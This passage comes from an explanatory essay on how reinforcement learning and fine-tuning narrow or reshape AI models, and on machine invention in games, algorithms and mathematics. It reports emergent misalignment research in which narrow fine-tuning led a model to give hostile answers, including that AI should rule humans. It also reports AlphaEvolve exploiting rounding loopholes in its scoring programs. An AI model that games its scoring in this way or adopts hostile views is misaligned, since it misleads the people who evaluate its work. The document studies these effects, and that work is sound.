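Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, or how much better that action does than the model's average. The covariance is positive when the actions the model is more likely to take also tend to work better. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time. Its entropy is then 0.33. If algebra works and training raises its share to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If only the diagram works and its share rises to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. The first case is more common because the methods a pretrained model uses most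 are usually its better ones. In a run that Cui and colleagues followed closely, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems.

Some of this loss of variety is harmless, since a model that has found the right method has no need to keep trying worse ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for low entropy without giving it the correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) contrasts such results with the more common advice to prevent entropy from collapsing, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a more severe collapse went with a larger mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

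The collapse in entropy is not inevitable. Cui and colleagues slowed it by restricting updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, which also improved their models' performance in mathematics. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, developers can also raise entropy by adjusting the limits on how much one update can change a token's probability. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns when they used other models or solutions from outside the model, so the formula may not hold everywhere.

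*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical training notes, reports mixed results with the covariance method, which delayed some collapses but didn't prevent them. In a run without the method, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, while in some other runs low entropy accompanied real improvement. Entropy alone therefore can't show whether a model has discarded bad solutions or good ones.

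### What a trained model can no longer find

A measure called pass@k comes closer to answering that. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems, X and Y, and training makes a model much better at X while eliminating its rare successes on Y:

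| | Success on X, one attempt | Success on Y, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good as the original model with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solves only one of the two problems, while the original almost always solves both.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.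 Over one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25, the original model had produced valid reasoning at least once for 24. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

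Training seemed to teach the models to choose better among solutions they could already produce. On a competition-level test, the original model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. For two of these problems, the researchers also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among the kinds of answer it already tended to give. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its original, however many attempts each was given.

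*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost solutions. Common training methods generate attempts in groups, often of eight, and a group without a success gives training nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but 92% of its groups of eight contain no success. Updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, so the model can lose the rare solution before training reinforces it.

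In Zhou's account, the loss comes from too few attempts and is not a necessary result of maximising reward. With unlimited attempts at every problem, training would strengthen any correct solution that the original model had some chance of producing. Zhou tested a remedy in which the original model tries each problem eight times before training on it begins. If all eight attempts fail, training keeps the new model close to the original on that problem instead of applying the usual reward. Zhou reports that this improved results with both one attempt and many, in three training runs of a model with seven billion parameters.

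Other researchers have found that training need not shrink the set of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points, but the changes varied widely. One model's score fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on a test of 500 problems, while another's rose from 91.7% to 96.4%.

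Their own method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems that the model could solve barely or not at all, showed it a teacher's solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning at a suitable level of difficulty. Across the five models, the number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must also have failed on 38 problems that the original models could solve.

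The length of training may also matter. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), as evidence that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that these gains were reportedly largest where the starting model was weak, and gives its own example from a specialised task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, its model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts tested. With 256 attempts each, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model could not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing by 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

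Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore better read as a common result of one way of training than as a limit on reinforcement learning. They leave open whether models trained at a larger scale would overtake the original ones. For the protein designer, how much this narrowing matters depends on how many candidates the laboratory can test. If it can make only one molecule, the best model is the one with the highest pass@1. If it can test 200 in a batch, a model that produces 200 versions of the same safe design may do worse than the original model.

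### Forgetting and carry-over

Training for one job can also damage abilities that the job does not use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a system has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both equal to 1, and its old task needs $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. A new task needs $w_1 = 3$ and does not depend on $w_2$. Training on the new task raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the system fails at the old task. Values of 3 and −1 would have worked for both tasks, but the new data does not push $w_2$ towards −1. Mixing in examples of the old task would supply that push.

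Narrow training can also improve other abilities. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 20 make 35, because 5 × 3 + 20 = 35. All the training puzzles had three numbers. Sprague and colleagues then tested the model on puzzles with four to six numbers and on tasks it had not trained for. They also tried fine-tuning the model on worked solutions to the same puzzle, written by another language model, before reinforcement learning. The percentages of correct answers were:

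| Training | Harder puzzles | Multiplication | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 29.8 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.8 | 24.4 | 62.6 | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.5 | 15.1 | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 13.7 | 26.6 | 62.8 | 69.7 |

Reinforcement learning on one kind of number puzzle made the model worse at multiplication but better at school mathematics and common-sense questions. Fine-tuning alone made it worse at every task in the table, and its school mathematics score fell by more than half. That score then rose to 69.7% after reinforcement learning on more three-number puzzles. The puzzles could hardly have retaught the model to solve word problems, so fine-tuning had probably changed how it answered questions but left most of its knowledge intact. However, its multiplication recovered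 less fully.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about fine-tuning more generally. A model's score on an old task can collapse because the model no longer applies knowledge it still has.

These figures come from a small model and a single puzzle. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that improved at mathematics did not improve much in other fields. They then trained one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model outside mathematics, while fine-tuning on written solutions often damaged its other abilities. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it usually changes the model less than imitating another writer's solutions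 does.

Even so, Sprague and colleagues describe a trade-off in reinforcement learning. A little training on such puzzles improves performance only on similar puzzles, while heavier training strengthens habits such as checking an answer and trying again but harms performance on broader tasks. They reduced the harm by first fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, rearranged to show it checking its work and retrying. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, this version got 35.0% of the multiplications right, more than the untrained model.

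### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Training on a narrow task causes forgetting, but it can also change a model's behavior more widely than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them code, in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

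A control experiment used the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples remained well behaved in other conversations, so the insecure code alone did not cause the change. The original model seems to have generalized from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm the user, which only the original examples implied.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why the effect was so broad in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained models on bad medical advice and tried to produce one that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved normally elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning failed, and they succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other fields. The broadly harmful version fitted the training data better than the narrow one for the same amount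 of change to the parameters, and was less affected by random changes to them.

This result, like forgetting, fits the account of gradient descent. A pretrained model has already learned what a malicious or careless adviser sounds like, so one small adjustment towards that character lowers the loss on every training example. To behave this way only on medical questions, the model would also have to distinguish medicine from other subjects, and the training data contain no good advice on other subjects to reward that distinction. Because training applies no pressure outside the task, a new behaviour can spread there just as an old skill can decay.

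A developer therefore can't assume that narrow training data will make a narrow system. If the protein designer is a general language model, training it to recommend only aggressive, untested designs might make it reckless about other things too. The risk is smaller for a system trained from scratch on protein data, which has no broader character to alter.

### Similar traps in people

People can also stop learning about things they have begun to ignore. In *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) had adults decide whether to approach or avoid objects that differed in several features. In one condition, participants saw an outcome only if they approached. Many settled on too simple a rule, such as avoiding every object with one feature when only a combination of two was harmful. Because they then avoided some harmless objects, they never saw the evidence that would have corrected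 them. Participants who saw every outcome were less likely to make this mistake. A language model in reinforcement learning is in a similar position, since it receives rewards only for the solutions it tries.

Young children seem to filter out less than adults do. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017), in *Costs of Selective Attention*, showed four- and five-year-olds and adults pairs of overlapping shapes, one red and one green, and told them to attend to one colour. Adults were better at noticing when the shape in that colour had changed, while children were better at noticing when the other shape had. The adults did better at the task but worse outside it, much like the transformers that predicted well only within their narrow range of training tasks.

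The comparison with people is limited, because an adult who misses a green shape can look again as soon as somebody asks about it, while a network that has learned to rely on grass and sand has to be retrained. A developer can also restore a copy of the system saved before its training, which is impossible with a person.

### Which kinds of narrowing last

A model's answering habits are the easiest to reverse. The model that became worse at multiplication after puzzle training had also started to give very short answers on unfamiliar tasks. In a later test, Sprague and colleagues made the model continue whenever it was about to finish, and its multiplication accuracy rose from 24.6% to 31.4%, slightly above its ordinary score before the puzzle training. They changed no parameters, so part of the apparent loss came from the model stopping too soon.

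A network keeps using a shortcut as long as it works on the training data. A million more photographs of cows on grass would not teach the network about shape, but if a modest number of photographs showed cows on beaches, using shape would reduce the loss. Somebody has to notice the shortcut first, though, and a standard test drawn from the same photographs will not reveal it.

Lost solutions are harder to recover from the trained model itself. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely tokens more often, until its entropy matched the original model's. With many attempts, it did slightly better than before but still solved fewer problems than the original. This is what we would expect from Zhou's explanation. If training has reduced the chance of a correct method to almost zero, more randomness mostly produces other mistakes. Recovering the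 method then requires outside help, such as a teacher's solutions, a search, or the original model.

The most durable gaps are in knowledge that a system never learned. Thousands of steps of training on the missing material did not close the gap in the filtered models. A protein-design system trained only on proteins would have gaps of this kind. One adapted from a foundation model could lose variety and pick up bad habits, but its developers could keep the foundation model and use it to propose unusual candidates for the specialised version to refine.

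## Cases of invention by single-task systems

Several programs that could work on only one kind of problem have found things that human experts missed, in some cases for decades, even though training often makes a system settle on the methods that already work best. Each program combined a source of candidates, such as moves or algorithms, with a way of judging them. People supplied part of each system, even if only the rules.

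### New moves in board games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Commentators first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The program had learned from human games to estimate how likely a human player was to choose a given move, and its estimate for this one was about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by 4–1.

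AlphaGo had started by imitating the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, so people had supplied much of its knowledge. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and, after three days of practice, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. The team then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, under the name AlphaZero.

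AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability $P(a)$ for each legal move $a$, along with a prediction of the result. Before each practice move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. At every position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average predicted result of the continuations searched through the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the move has been tried, $N$ is the number of continuations searched through the position, and $c$ sets how much weight untried moves get. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 100$. A natural move with a probability of 0.8, an average result of 0.5 and 90 tries scores about 0.59. An odd-looking move with a probability of 0.05, an average result of 0.45 and only two tries scores about 0.62, so the search examines it next. If its results are good, the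 search keeps returning to it.

After the game, the training program adjusts the network to predict the final result and to give each move a probability close to its share of the search. These shares are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's first guess, because the search looks further ahead. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

Self-play therefore produced the candidates, and the game results showed how good they were. People supplied the rules, the learning method and enough computing power for 44 million practice games of chess. The formula gives extra weight to rarely tried moves, which resembles a curiosity bonus, but this only helps the program find the move most likely to win. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero's inventions are exploratory, because the rules of the game never change.

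Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero's chess, since its surprising moves might be only long calculations that no person could follow. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the moves it preferred from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that appeared more in AlphaZero's games than in human games and that a less trained copy of the network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The group was small, and practice on similar puzzles could explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that some of what AlphaZero had found would work as general advice.

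### New algorithms

An algorithm that saves work stays useful, and mathematicians keep records of the best ones. The usual method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices (tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. Applied twice, his method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such methods into a game for one player, and built AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, to play it. A three-dimensional table of numbers $T$, called a tensor, records which products belong in which entry of the answer. A method with $R$ multiplications corresponds to a way of writing this table as a sum of $R$ simple pieces:

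$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r,$$

where three lists of numbers, $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$, determine each piece. Every move subtracts one piece and costs a point, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A finished game therefore always gives a correct method, and a shorter game gives one with fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor reduced the record number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices from 49 to 47, though only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. Its designers devised the game it played and supplied practice puzzles as well as rules. They made each puzzle by adding up random pieces, so they already knew a solution. But all of this material came from a single field.

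AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 5×5 matrices using 96 multiplications, down from the previous record of 98, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by rearranging AlphaTensor's method until they could remove one multiplication. They used no neural network, so part of AlphaTensor's contribution was a good starting point.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in 2023, gets its candidates from a language model. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions along each axis so that no three form a line. In four dimensions, which corresponds to the card game Set, the answer is 20. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, compared with 496 for the largest previously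 known.

The language model read two of the best programs so far and wrote a new one, which gave every point in the grid a priority. A fixed routine, written by the researchers, added points in that order and skipped any that would complete a line. The program's score was the size of the resulting set, and good programs went back into the pool for the model to build on. A typical run tried about a million programs. In a related search, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry. This helped them raise a lower bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions.

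AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way but lets versions of Google's Gemini models rewrite whole programs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, set by Strassen's method. It also showed that 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

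Later in 2025, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to study the limits of algorithms that divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Researchers already knew that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best possible number is as hard as a large class of problems thought to have no fast solution. AlphaEvolve found a structure that lowered this figure to 98.7%.

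Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and improved on the best known results in several. The system exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, such as rounding errors, so the researchers had to write stricter programs. Adding expert hints to the instructions often led to better results. People were therefore still doing skilled work on both the problems and the scoring programs.

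### What the language model contributes

AlphaZero and AlphaTensor were trained only in their own domains, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models with much broader training. The later systems also differ in that they search through programs, so the contrast may not mean that harder inventions need broader knowledge. A short program can describe a huge structure, and a language model trained on code can make sensible changes to it, whereas random edits would usually break it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried StarCoder, a model trained almost entirely on code, and reported that the exact choice of model mattered little if it had been trained on enough code. FunSearch thus needed a model trained on a wide range of programs, but there is no sign that the model needed training on unrelated subjects such as law or cooking.

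The case for breadth is somewhat stronger with AlphaEvolve, which did better when it could use a larger Gemini model as well as a smaller one. But larger models are usually also better at programming, so this comparison cannot separate breadth of knowledge from skill at the task. Breadth more clearly makes a system easier to reuse. AlphaTensor's designers had to build a game for one family of problems, while AlphaEvolve's users can take on a new problem by writing a new scoring program.

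A protein-design system could use a language model in the same way, to write programs that propose molecules. It would also need a way to score the molecules. A computer can score a million cap sets cheaply and exactly, but testing a million proteins in a laboratory would cost far more. A program could predict binding instead, but it may have loopholes too.

### General models on open mathematical problems

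By 2026, general language models were proving open conjectures without a search program built for each one. Announcements of such proofs are hard to assess. The mathematician Terence Tao has objected that developers announce successes and leave out failures, and often do not disclose how much a result cost, how far people guided the model, or how much of the solution was already published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test designed to meet most of these objections.

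Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 652 still open, he selected 68 that seemed especially interesting and difficult. AI models then had to prove or disprove these conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and could consult 476,000 mathematical papers but no person. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none.

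Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and the total rose to five at a cost of more than $220,000. One of these was the oldest problem on the list, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

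Lean guarantees that these proofs are correct, but not that they contain new ideas. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would probably need some, though he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method. Human experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. Experts had already raised this doubt about a set of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

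OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model covering 372 problems in most areas of mathematics. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total.

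Much of this work was still unchecked in the weeks that followed. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 such problems, or about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs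 to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a valid Lean proof may not support the paper published with it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof behind another claim, announced on 26 October, about the foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with the proof. Also on 26 October, OpenAI released a disproof of an important hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to study the disproof, but the group stressed that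 taking part did not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

Bloom's list provides a partial check on the October release, because he fixed it before the results appeared. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. That is impressive for problems OpenAI did not pick, but it does not give the model's success rate, since the total includes everyone's solutions and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power went into the failures. Sutherland has called on the company to publish the problems its model could not solve. Without them, mathematicians cannot tell which kinds of problem are beyond it. Most reports of invention by machines, including those about AlphaTensor and FunSearch, have the same gap, because people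 chose problems that looked suitable and had a strong incentive to publish the successes.

The October manuscripts contain some evidence that breadth helps, at least within mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite technique in two of the solutions. The technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative" and thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. A system that knew only one of those fields might never have tried the technique. But the fields are neighbouring parts of a single discipline, so the example does not show that training on text outside mathematics helped the model.

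### Whether creativity requires curiosity

Whether the system deserves Sauer's word "creative" is a different question. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard (2023) argues that the language models of that year could not be creative, because creativity requires curiosity and they had none. She accepts that such models produce new and valuable things, which is enough for Boden's definition. But we don't call an oyster creative for producing a new and beautiful pearl.

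Brainard starts from the philosopher Berys Gaut's principle that a creative person cannot know precisely in advance both what the result will be and how to reach it. A carpenter building a dollhouse is being creative if he works out the design along the way, but not if he follows a printed plan. Creative work therefore always yields something worth knowing or understanding. It also requires agency, because calling people creative praises them, and praise makes sense only if they are responsible for what they did. Brainard argues that it would be surprising if this agency had nothing to do with the knowledge gained, so creative people must act partly out of curiosity, to find something out.

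The game and algorithm programs meet some of these conditions. Even AlphaZero's designers did not know in advance which moves it would discover. But its only objective was winning, and it is hard to see how anything it learned could matter to it. So neither AlphaZero nor FunSearch was creative on Brainard's account, even though AlphaZero found moves that grandmasters could learn from and FunSearch found a previously unknown cap set. Her own example from science is AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, which predicts the shapes of proteins. She treats it as a case of valuable creation without curiosity, so her argument is compatible with invention by systems that lack curiosity.

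Reactions to the October manuscripts show that the credit a source deserves can be judged separately from its results. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, quotes one mathematician as saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The medal is among the highest honours in mathematics. A correct proof establishes the same theorem whether or not its source deserves a medal, just as a protein binds to its target regardless of what designed it.

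Brainard's argument can also be challenged as an account of human creativity. Her two carpenters differ in method as well as motive, since only the curious one improvises. Suppose a third carpenter is bored by dollhouses but has to design an original one to get paid. She tries unfamiliar joints, keeps the ones that hold, and builds something nobody has built before. Most people would call her work creative. Brainard could reply that she still wanted to know which joints would hold. But she wanted to know only because it would help her finish the job, and a search program also gathers information because it helps with the task. If that kind of motive is enough, the carpenter differs from AlphaZero in whether the outcome matters to her, which is a question about agency more than curiosity.

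Curiosity has a clearer role in what people do with the results. Brainard notes that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way, and argues that science still needs people who want the explanation. A mathematical proof is supposed to explain its result, but not every reader can follow the explanation. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of its author could not understand the October paper on one of his favourite problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the papers' new ideas to lead to many further results if mathematicians come to understand them, though he says people might hand that task to AI models too.

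Some of Brainard's reasons apply less well to newer systems. She said that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could not work through intermediate steps or criticise its own drafts, which later reasoning models do routinely. She also argued that a model pursues only the goals people give it. People did choose the problem and the test in the cases where the record is clear, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. The October release may be different. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of its very specific questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked.

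## Specialised and general systems compared on the same work

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion 18 years later. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) explains that programmers got round the apparent need for general intelligence by turning chess into a search through a tree of moves and replies, which computers could already do. This worked because chess has a fixed set of moves and a definite test for winning.

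In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the greatest champions of Jeopardy!, a quiz show that looked harder to reduce to a search because its clues cover almost any subject and often involve wordplay. A short forum essay, *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, says that Watson was clearly not a general intelligence and needed only big data and clever algorithms. It adds that AI scientists of earlier decades would have expected the task to require general intelligence, but it names nobody who predicted this.

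A failed forecast of this kind shows that a specialised system can do a task, but a general system built later may still do it better, as has happened in several fields.

### Mathematics and programming contests

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to prove mathematical statements in the proof-checking language Lean. With a second specialised program for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

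A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems, so its preparation was partly specialised. Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that proves results in Lean, solved five of the six problems in 2025, as many as each language model. General models had caught up, and they worked without a translator. The GPT-6 Astra model that settled several of Erdős's conjectures in 2026 was also general, though it relied on Lean to check its proofs.

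Programming allows a closer comparison because OpenAI built both systems. In 2024 it trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming to produce o1-ioi, named after the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers also designed a procedure for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and software chose 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points, close to the median human contestant. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored about 396, well above the gold threshold of about 360. It had learned in training to write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one.

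Despite this result, OpenAI's ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show that specialising helped. The extra training raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the selection procedure raised it to 2,214. The newer o3, a general model, then reached 2,724, a larger gain over o1 than specialising had produced. A comparison of an old specialist with a new generalist therefore reflects the models' age as well as their breadth.

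### Questions from the laboratory

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions include experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the answer has to follow from it. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

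The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence about specialisation than it seems. All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, so their average may reflect that family's weaknesses. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size, training or settings. They also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are in the general group, although Google's and OpenAI's models took the top places. The researchers counted every refusal as wrong, which put the general group at a disadvantage because Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer some biochemistry questions.

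Misreading fine detail in an image accounted for a median of 33.4% of errors across models. Another 21.5% came from falling back on a familiar scientific explanation when the image showed something else. Training on more chemistry text would not fix the first problem and might worsen the second. The models needed to focus on the evidence in the image, and a broadly trained system can have that kind of narrow focus.

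Together, the 28 models answered 32.0% of cross-disciplinary questions correctly, compared with 38.6% of questions within a single discipline. This fits the idea that breadth helps in laboratory science, but the cross-disciplinary questions may simply have been harder.

### One dataset, two sizes of model

One of the four "specialised" models, Intern-S1-Pro, is the generalist in another comparison. Its developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory call it a "Specializable Generalist". *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with a biology specialist on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models were trained on the same underlying biological data, which the team had reworded into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro.

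Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 points and the specialist 39.2, and the specialist did better on only four of the 21 tasks. Nearly half of the total difference comes from two tasks, predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces and what kind of reaction an enzyme catalyses. On the other 19, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead was about 8 points. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, far more than the specialist. The team attributes its lead to this larger size and to stronger general reasoning, but the comparison can't separate their effects because nobody trained an equally large specialist.

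The same report gives scores for general models with no known training on this dataset. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.0 on the biology tasks and GPT-5.2 averaged 10.2, so even the small specialist beat them easily. On questions about microscope images, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 and Intern-S1-Pro 63.3. Broad ability helped little on raw sequences without the relevant training, but it helped considerably on images that a person could describe in words. These are the developer's own figures, and the general models may have lost some points because they were unfamiliar with the required answer format.

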